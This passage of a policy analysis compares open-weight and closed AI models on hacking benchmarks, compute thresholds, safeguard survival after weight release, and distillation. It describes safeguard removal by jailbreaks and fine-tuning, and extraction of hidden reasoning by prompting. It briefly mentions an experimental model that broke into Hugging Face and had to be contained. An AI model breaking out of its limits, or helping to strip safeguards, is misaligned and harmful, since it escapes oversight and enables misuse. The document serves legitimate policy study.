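Britain and the United States jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 that July, with the American side represented by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw to the final and most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged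 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 also trailed the most capable American models on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the tests they could run, and they did not convert the scores into a lag in months.

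In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits in Anthropic's tests. If that comparison is right, open-weight models were four to five months behind on this skill, measured from Mythos Preview's announcement in April to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. This one release closed most of the gap to Mythos Preview, though the leaders had improved since April.

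Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 further behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that the model matched the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch AI counted back from October. GLM-5.3 had already been available for several weeks by then, so its lag on release was probably closer to five months. That would agree fairly well with Anthropic's comparison and falls within AISI's range.

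### Why the measurements differ

| Study | Date | Type of test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General benchmarks | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General benchmarks | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
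| UK AISI / CAISI | July 2026 | Exploits and a simulated attack | Not given in months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Tasks of different lengths | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General benchmarks | 64 days on release, 93 days a month later |

How far a follower lags depends heavily on the type of task. On general benchmarks, Kimi K3 was about three months behind at release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published. But Kimi K3 was far behind at building exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see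 few examples of advanced hacking.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, praised the scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3 but noticed some brittleness. Clark has a stake in the comparison because he co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot. However, Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot practise on. If so, lags measured on public benchmarks are shorter than the real ones.

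Even two indexes from the same company can disagree. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis's main index, according to Willison (2026), it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Estimates for older models differ more. Raschka's 71-day gap for Llama 3.1 405B goes back to May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that scores models relative to the best of their period, found that open-weight models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 came out that December, more than seven months after GPT-4o.

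Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's best performance. AISI made no special effort to get more out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. In the Kimi K3 test, AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on, so the scores overstate how much more a criminal could do with a closed model than with Kimi K3.

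AISI's comparison also favours expensive models, because it gave every model the same number of tokens even though token prices differ. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^71, or about 76%. Real attempts are not independent, however, and a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time.

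Most studies count only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI lists unreleased models as another reason its estimate of the lag may be too low. Followers also hold models back, though usually for a shorter time. Moonshot, for example, sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. The date that matters for availability risk is when anyone can download the model, while for frontier risk it is when a developer first has the model, which outsiders often don't know.

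### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

The formal model of Pilz and colleagues explains why a lag exists at all. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b operations of training compute, and that compute produces a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is the efficiency of training algorithms. As both improve, a given performance p requires less investment i (the access effect), and a given investment yields higher performance (the performance effect). Followers therefore eventually reach every capability but never catch up with the leader.

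This result depends on three simplifying assumptions, and the paper relaxes each of them. In the basic model, every developer's spending stays constant, but in practice the largest companies have increased theirs fastest, which lengthens the lag. All developers also have the same technical improvements in the model, but leading companies keep many discoveries secret, which lengthens the lag further. Finally, developers in the model can use only models they trained themselves. This leaves out published weights and theft, either of which can give a follower the capability at once.

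A leader can also run out of room to improve. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them and smaller developers catch up. The same could happen with a dangerous capability if a moderately good model were enough to cause the harm.

### When a capability passes under a compute threshold

The access effect also sets a limit on how long a fixed compute threshold covers a capability. Suppose that a capability takes C FLOP to train today and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is C/g^t. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives

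t = ln(C/T) / ln(g).

If a capability first takes 10^27 FLOP and g is 3, a developer could reproduce it with 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, after ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years. The delay depends on C and T only through their ratio, so going from 10^26 to the European threshold of 10^25 would take just as long.

The value of g is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. That makes g 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, and the crossing time 2.5 years. The figure is old, and language models may have improved at a different rate. The crossing would take 1.4 years if g were 5, one year if it were 10, and four months if it were 1,000.

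Cheaper hardware doesn't change this result, because the laws use operations, not dollars, as their measure, but it does let a follower afford a capability sooner. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. If g is 2.5, the two effects together would cut the cost of a capability by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford it after about 1.8 years.

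The price of running a model does not show how much compute someone would need to train it again, because a provider can charge less if its model is smaller, its chips are cheaper or its profit margin is lower. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Treating this 45-fold price difference as a fall in training compute would give an unsupported estimate that a capability passes from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

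### Why followers arrive sooner than the formula predicts

Epoch AI's index includes two cases in which a follower matched a leader with less compute much sooner than the formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 142.0. DeepSeek's updated R1 model scored 142.2 with about an eighth of the compute. At g = 3, an eightfold saving should take 1.9 years, but DeepSeek released its model only three months after Anthropic's. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025 (148.2 against 147.4). It took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. The formula gives about four years for a saving that large, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4.

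Part of the explanation is that leaders often use more compute than a capability requires. The C in the formula should be the smallest amount of compute that would work at the time, but the first developer to reach a capability is unlikely to find that minimum. A month after Grok 4 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0 with perhaps an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Because this took only a month, most of the difference between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 probably doesn't come from yearly progress in algorithms. Differences in inference compute may also contribute.

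Followers also increase their own training compute. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 in April 2026, just below the European threshold. This is an increase of about 2.2 times a year. If a follower's compute grows by a factor of h a year while the compute needed falls by a factor of g, the gap shrinks by a factor of g × h a year. With g at 3 and h at 2.2, a follower that starts with a tenth of the necessary compute catches up in 1.2 years instead of 2.1. However, growing compute will eventually bring some followers under the rules. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, already above the European threshold.

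A follower can also learn from the leader, and the formula does not include this. The follower knows that the capability is possible, can read published research and hire people who worked on earlier models, and may use distillation.

The remaining difference comes from how the lag is measured. If a leader keeps a model private for three months and a follower publishes at once, a true lag of seven months looks like four. Tuning to benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter, because a follower can match a leader's score before it matches the leader's ability. The Kimi K3 exploit tests suggest that this error can be large for some skills. GLM-5.3's results suggest that tuning doesn't fully explain the short lags, since the model was still only four to five months behind in Anthropic's tests, which required working exploits.

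For compute thresholds, the formula's estimate of two years is too optimistic. Grok 4's training compute was above the American threshold, but within seven months anyone could download a model with about the same general score whose training compute was below even the lower European threshold.

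## What happens to safeguards when model weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses every safeguard that runs on its own servers, and users can undo the safeguards inside the model. Researchers have had some success with models that never learned the dangerous material, but this works better for biology than for hacking.

### Which safeguards survive a download

| Safeguard | How it protects a closed model | After someone downloads the weights |
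|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Still present, but users can remove them |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Identity checks | The developer verifies customers before granting access | Gone |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse | Gone |
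| Bans | The developer closes a misuser's account | Gone |
| Repair and withdrawal | The developer fixes the model or takes it offline | Existing copies keep working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the last row with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

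Z.ai's safeguards for GLM-5.3 included systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Of these, only the effects of the training are included in the published weights. Companies that host open-weight models can add their own filters and ban users, but someone who wants to misuse a model can choose a careless host or rent a server and run the model privately.

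Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) and Grok 4.5 (xAI) with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. These are prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every user at once.

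### Models released with weak safeguards

Some open-weight models refuse few requests even before anyone modifies them. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

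The US government's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and chose the most effective one for each model it tested. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it 10 exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, each with up to 300 turns. The difference is probably that these tasks weren't framed as openly malicious. SaferAI's tasks may have been similar. A model that refuses only when users state bad intentions offers little protection, because a criminal can present an attack as ordinary security work. A stricter model would also turn away real security researchers, because they ask for much the same things.

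GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without extra filters, as a private user could, but tested the American closed models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter. This is a fair comparison of what someone trying to misuse the models would face, but it doesn't show which developer did better at training its model to refuse. CAISI also didn't test any altered copies, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

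Earlier Chinese models did worse. NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. GLM-5.2's better results suggest some progress, although a different company developed it and CAISI used different tests.

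Corroboration from outside CAISI is useful because CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to declare that "American AI dominates". Britain's AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers only had to retry a few times. AISI and CAISI also found no effective safeguards against hacking when they jointly tested Kimi K3.

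### Safeguards that users remove

A government could require developers within its reach to improve their refusal training, which would improve the results above but do much less against people who alter the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and more fine-tuning can quickly bring a hidden capability back, which is also why refusals are fragile.

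People who want to misuse a model don't need the skill to remove its safeguards themselves, because one person can alter the model and share the result with everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

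Removing refusals also has a bigger effect on larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, for dangerous chemical, biological and hacking ability. They tested each model with and without its safeguards, and the gap between the two versions widened with model size. Small models have little dangerous ability to begin with, so removing their refusals changes less.

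### Filtering the training data

Attackers can't uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of key terms. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The other version used a small language model to check the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

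The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering was substantially resistant to this, whereas several hundred steps or fewer usually defeat protections that developers add after the main training.

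The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as these attacks, and a determined group could train on more than the attacks did. The models were also small. By the formula for training compute, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a 140th of DeepSeek-V3's total. Even the unfiltered model got only about half of the four-choice biology questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing. A far more capable model might work out missing facts from related ones, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

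The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with "circuit breaking", which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down on harmful subjects. This helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. This is a serious weakness because models that search the web are now common. But the attacker has to find the information, which may be hard if the dangerous details aren't public.

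Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can work for whole fields of science, but works poorly for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking knowledge is especially difficult to filter because defenders need much of it too. Z.ai also attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains over its predecessor to training done after the base model was built, so filtering the base model's training data might not have prevented them.

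### Tamper-resistant training and worst-case tests

Other researchers train a finished model to resist later changes, but their methods have a poor record so far. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two representative defences are still brittle against simple variations on known attacks. Defences are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this with a common test of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering harder.

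A developer that can't prevent others from altering its model can at least test how dangerous an altered version would be before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in hacking, with practice on security puzzles. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk.

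This kind of test is more informative than counting refusals, because it measures what the model can do once its refusals are removed. But the result can go out of date while the weights stay public, since attackers may later have better training data, better tools or more compute than the testers had. In this case the developer also chose the threshold, ran the test and decided what to do about the result.

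### Do open weights make closed-model safeguards "moot"?

An open-weight model that will help with an attack makes a closed model's refusal pointless only if it is as good as the closed model at the harmful task and misusers can run it. It must also add to what they could already do; otherwise, publishing it has not weakened any safeguards.

A simple model shows how these conditions fit together. Let B be the harm an average misuser would do without either model, O the harm with the open-weight model, and C the harm with the closed model if it had no safeguards. Suppose the safeguards work perfectly. Without an open-weight alternative they prevent C − B. If a share s of misusers can switch to the open-weight model, the safeguards prevent

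(C − B) − s(O − B).

Suppose misusers would cause 30 units of harm using a closed model without safeguards, 16 using an open-weight model and 10 using neither. If safeguards stop them from misusing the closed model but half can switch to the open-weight one, the safeguards prevent 17 units of harm, compared with 20 if no one could switch. The safeguards prevent nothing only if every misuser can switch and the open-weight model is just as useful to them as the closed one.

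In July 2026, open-weight models were well behind the best closed models at building exploits, as the ExploitBench results showed. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 could often complete the early stages of a long attack but never a whole one. An attacker who wanted the best available help still had good reason to prefer a closed model.

Anyone able to run GLM-5.3 can get roughly the help with browser exploits that Anthropic restricted in April. Safeguards on the newest closed models still restrict access to whatever those models can do beyond that level, so publishing the weights has partly undermined safeguards on an older capability but not on the latest ones.

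Running a large model privately also takes resources. CAISI used data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, though customers can rent such chips by the hour. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the surrounding software, which lets a model use files and run code. An organised criminal group can probably manage both the hardware and the software, while a casual misuser may give up. The share of misusers who can switch to a privately run model will grow as smaller models improve.

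Safeguards on closed models also limit what a model does on its own, and these limits still matter when a rival releases an open-weight model. OpenAI needed to contain the experimental model that broke into Hugging Face, regardless of what other developers had published.

### The marginal-risk argument

In the formula above, O − B is the open-weight model's marginal risk, the extra harm it makes possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk. A chatbot's ability to explain how a disease spreads is poor evidence of danger if a search engine gives the same explanation.

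They propose starting with a specific threat, then assessing how serious it already is without open-weight models and how well existing defences work. The next steps are to look for evidence that open-weight models make the threat worse, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. When they applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. That finding concerned the evidence available in 2024, when open-weight models were much weaker than GLM-5.3.

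Critics reply that small increments accumulate. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the harm an attacker can do by 5% over the one before. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but the total increase is 1.05^10 − 1, or about 63%. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so a rule based only on the latest increase might never be triggered.

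The choice of baseline should therefore depend on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish can reasonably ask what its model would add to those already available, since holding it back won't remove the others. A legislature that could restrict a series of releases should compare the series with a fixed starting point, such as the models available when the law passed. It should also count improvements in defence over the same period, which could offset some or all of the 63%.

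### What people gain from open weights

Some users care a great deal about privacy and independence from suppliers. A hospital or law firm may be unwilling to send confidential records to an AI company, and a closed provider can raise its prices or cut off a customer, perhaps because of a dispute between governments. Users who run published weights themselves avoid these problems because no outsider controls their copy of the model, but that lack of control also makes misuse hard to stop.

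Publishing weights gives researchers access that closed developers rarely allow. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research, and Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Foerster told Hall that academics who study offensive hacking find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those who study defence. Deep Ignorance depended on access to weights, and the team published its models so that others could test the results.

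Some open-weight models also attract users because they are cheaper. AISI estimated from the developers' advertised prices that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. But CAISI found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Still, Hall, citing Mozilla, reports that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

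Economists have little direct evidence of what advanced open-weight AI is worth, as CFG's *Beyond the binary* acknowledges. The paper cites an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national economies, but ordinary open-source software may be a poor guide, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model and publish it for free.

Open weights also have security benefits. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, which restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing give only to selected organisations. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware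 gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

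## How much do followers depend on the leaders?

Rules on leaders may also restrain followers indirectly. If followers advance mainly by copying, a rule that slows the leaders or makes them guard their models more closely will slow the followers too. The same rule will barely affect followers that advance mainly through their own research.

Followers can learn from leaders by training on the answers of a leader's model (distillation), reading published research, seeing which approaches work, hiring people who know the methods, stealing weights or other secrets, and building on models that leaders publish. Distillation has caused the most argument, because American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing it secretly and on a large scale.

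### How distillation works

Distillation is a standard technique, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute concerns developers who train on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. The leading companies' terms of service forbid this, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways a follower can use a stronger model to train its own. The follower can ask the stronger model to write new training examples, spell out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing training data, or grade the answers of the model in training. Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning to keep followers from training on it, but carefully worded prompts can still draw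 it out.

How much a follower gains from copying a stronger model's answers depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good solutions. A follower can easily use copied answers in both of these stages. They are much less useful in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

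### The evidence that Chinese developers distil

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The rough token figures below assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range that Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, used for Moonshot and MiniMax in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

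| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive answers | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130 to 325 billion |

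Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet, between April 22 and June 5. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, of distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies claimed that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from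 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. They called distillation the core of how these companies build models, and said that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost left out what it spent on distilled data.

These are all accusations. Anthropic competes with the companies it named, and the American government treats China as a rival. Outsiders cannot inspect the account records, and CNAS relies largely on the American companies' own reports. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the agencies' claims as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

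Some evidence also comes from people with less reason to exaggerate. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, two researchers who think most people overrate distillation have no doubt that Chinese developers use it for supervised fine-tuning. They say this is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. It is reasonable to accept that some Chinese developers distil American models, but the accusers have published very little about how much those developers gain from it.

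### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

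Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other AI specialists criticised the lack of evidence. Some also rejected the word "theft", because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the charge baseless and said that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

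Xian's dates understate the time available, since Anthropic first announced Fable 5 on June 9, about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Five weeks is too short to train a model of that size from scratch, but it could be enough to collect answers for a late stage of training. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because of the timing. Earlier Claude models might have affected it. Anthropic's February accusation concerned those models, and the American agencies say Moonshot had been extracting answers from Claude and GPT since mid-2025.

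### How much distillation adds

CNAS infers that distillation matters from the effort companies put into it, since well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would be making a serious mistake if it brought them nothing. China also had few firms selling expert-written training data, so its developers needed another source. The amount of distilled data is also large. Lambert estimates 150 billion to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, while DeepSeek-R1's whole fine-tuning set was about 6.4 billion tokens, according to an Epoch AI estimate that CNAS cites.

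Lambert nevertheless wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he would not call distillation a crucial factor. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That may be too dismissive, since by his own assumption they would make up between a quarter and three-fifths of R1's fine-tuning set. His argument about reinforcement learning is more convincing. This stage of training now accounts for more of a model's final ability, and a large run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Using a leading American model to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive, and the model in training has to produce the attempts itself anyway.

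In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) similarly argues that copied examples give a model a useful starting point, but that reinforcement learning brings the large gains. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that it could train a reasoning model without any such examples, though less efficiently. Beren is a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other companies' models, and so knows the practice at first hand but also has an interest in defending it.

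Lambert and Brand think distillation can gain a follower "a few months" in a specific field where a leader is far ahead, which they consider a modest boost. They point out that if distillation were enough, any developer could catch up with GLM-5.2 by training on its output, and this has not happened. But the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leaders on general tests, so losing that boost in many fields at once could nearly double the lag.

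The latest evidence suggests more dependence than Lambert and Beren expected. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 on November 23, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. Better safeguards may have delayed Z.ai's largest model, but they did not stop it from improving a smaller one.

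In Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, the investor Kevin Xu expects that losing access to American models would set Chinese labs back only temporarily. He argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil because they lack good data, while a group such as Alibaba can draw on its other businesses. Anthropic's later accusation that Alibaba also distils weakens that distinction. Xu's forecast also rests on the argument that paying experts to write training data is much easier than making advanced chips, so Chinese suppliers would appear if developers needed them. Lambert and Brand were hearing of new suppliers by July.

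### Could a rule on leaders stop distillation?

Distillers have to use the leaders' models, so a rule could require leaders to verify customers, look for suspicious patterns of use and warn one another. Existing duties to protect unreleased weights don't help against distillation, because a distiller doesn't need the weights.

Intermediaries make such a rule hard to apply. Cloud companies sell their own customers access to Claude and GPT and promise them privacy, so the models' developers may see little of that traffic. Routing services such as OpenRouter can forward requests under their own credentials. Resellers known as "transfer stations" serve users in blocked countries and mix distillation requests with ordinary ones for coding or translation. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

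A duty that applied only to leaders would therefore leave large gaps, and extending it to cloud companies and resellers would close some of them. CNAS also recommends government guidance on antitrust and privacy law, because uncertainty about these laws discourages American companies from sharing warnings.

Withholding a model is more effective, since nobody can distil a model they cannot use. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. Z.ai may have learned something from other American models, but Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Z.ai probably developed much of this ability through its own reinforcement learning.

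### Published research and followers' own inventions

Followers can make many technical advances without a leader's budget. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. About half of the advances would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train the 2019 language model GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used by nearly all language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

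Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and the leaders' secret methods. He also didn't study fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Among advances that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 advances that the catalogue lists for DeepSeek-V3, and even that count may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. The other 12 came from outside the company, but not necessarily from the leaders, since universities publish many such methods.

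Moonshot has made advances of its own. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that uses Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version of the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text. The company says changes to design, training and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into capability, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. Distillation could explain some of the improvement in data but not the new architecture, because a model's answers do not reveal how its developer built it.

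A rule on leaders can do little to limit what followers learn from published research. The older research is already public, leaders already keep many of their newest methods secret, and Chinese developers publish much of their own work. Transparency laws that forced leaders to reveal training methods could even help followers, but the American state laws mainly cover risks and safety testing.

### Examples, staff, theft and open releases

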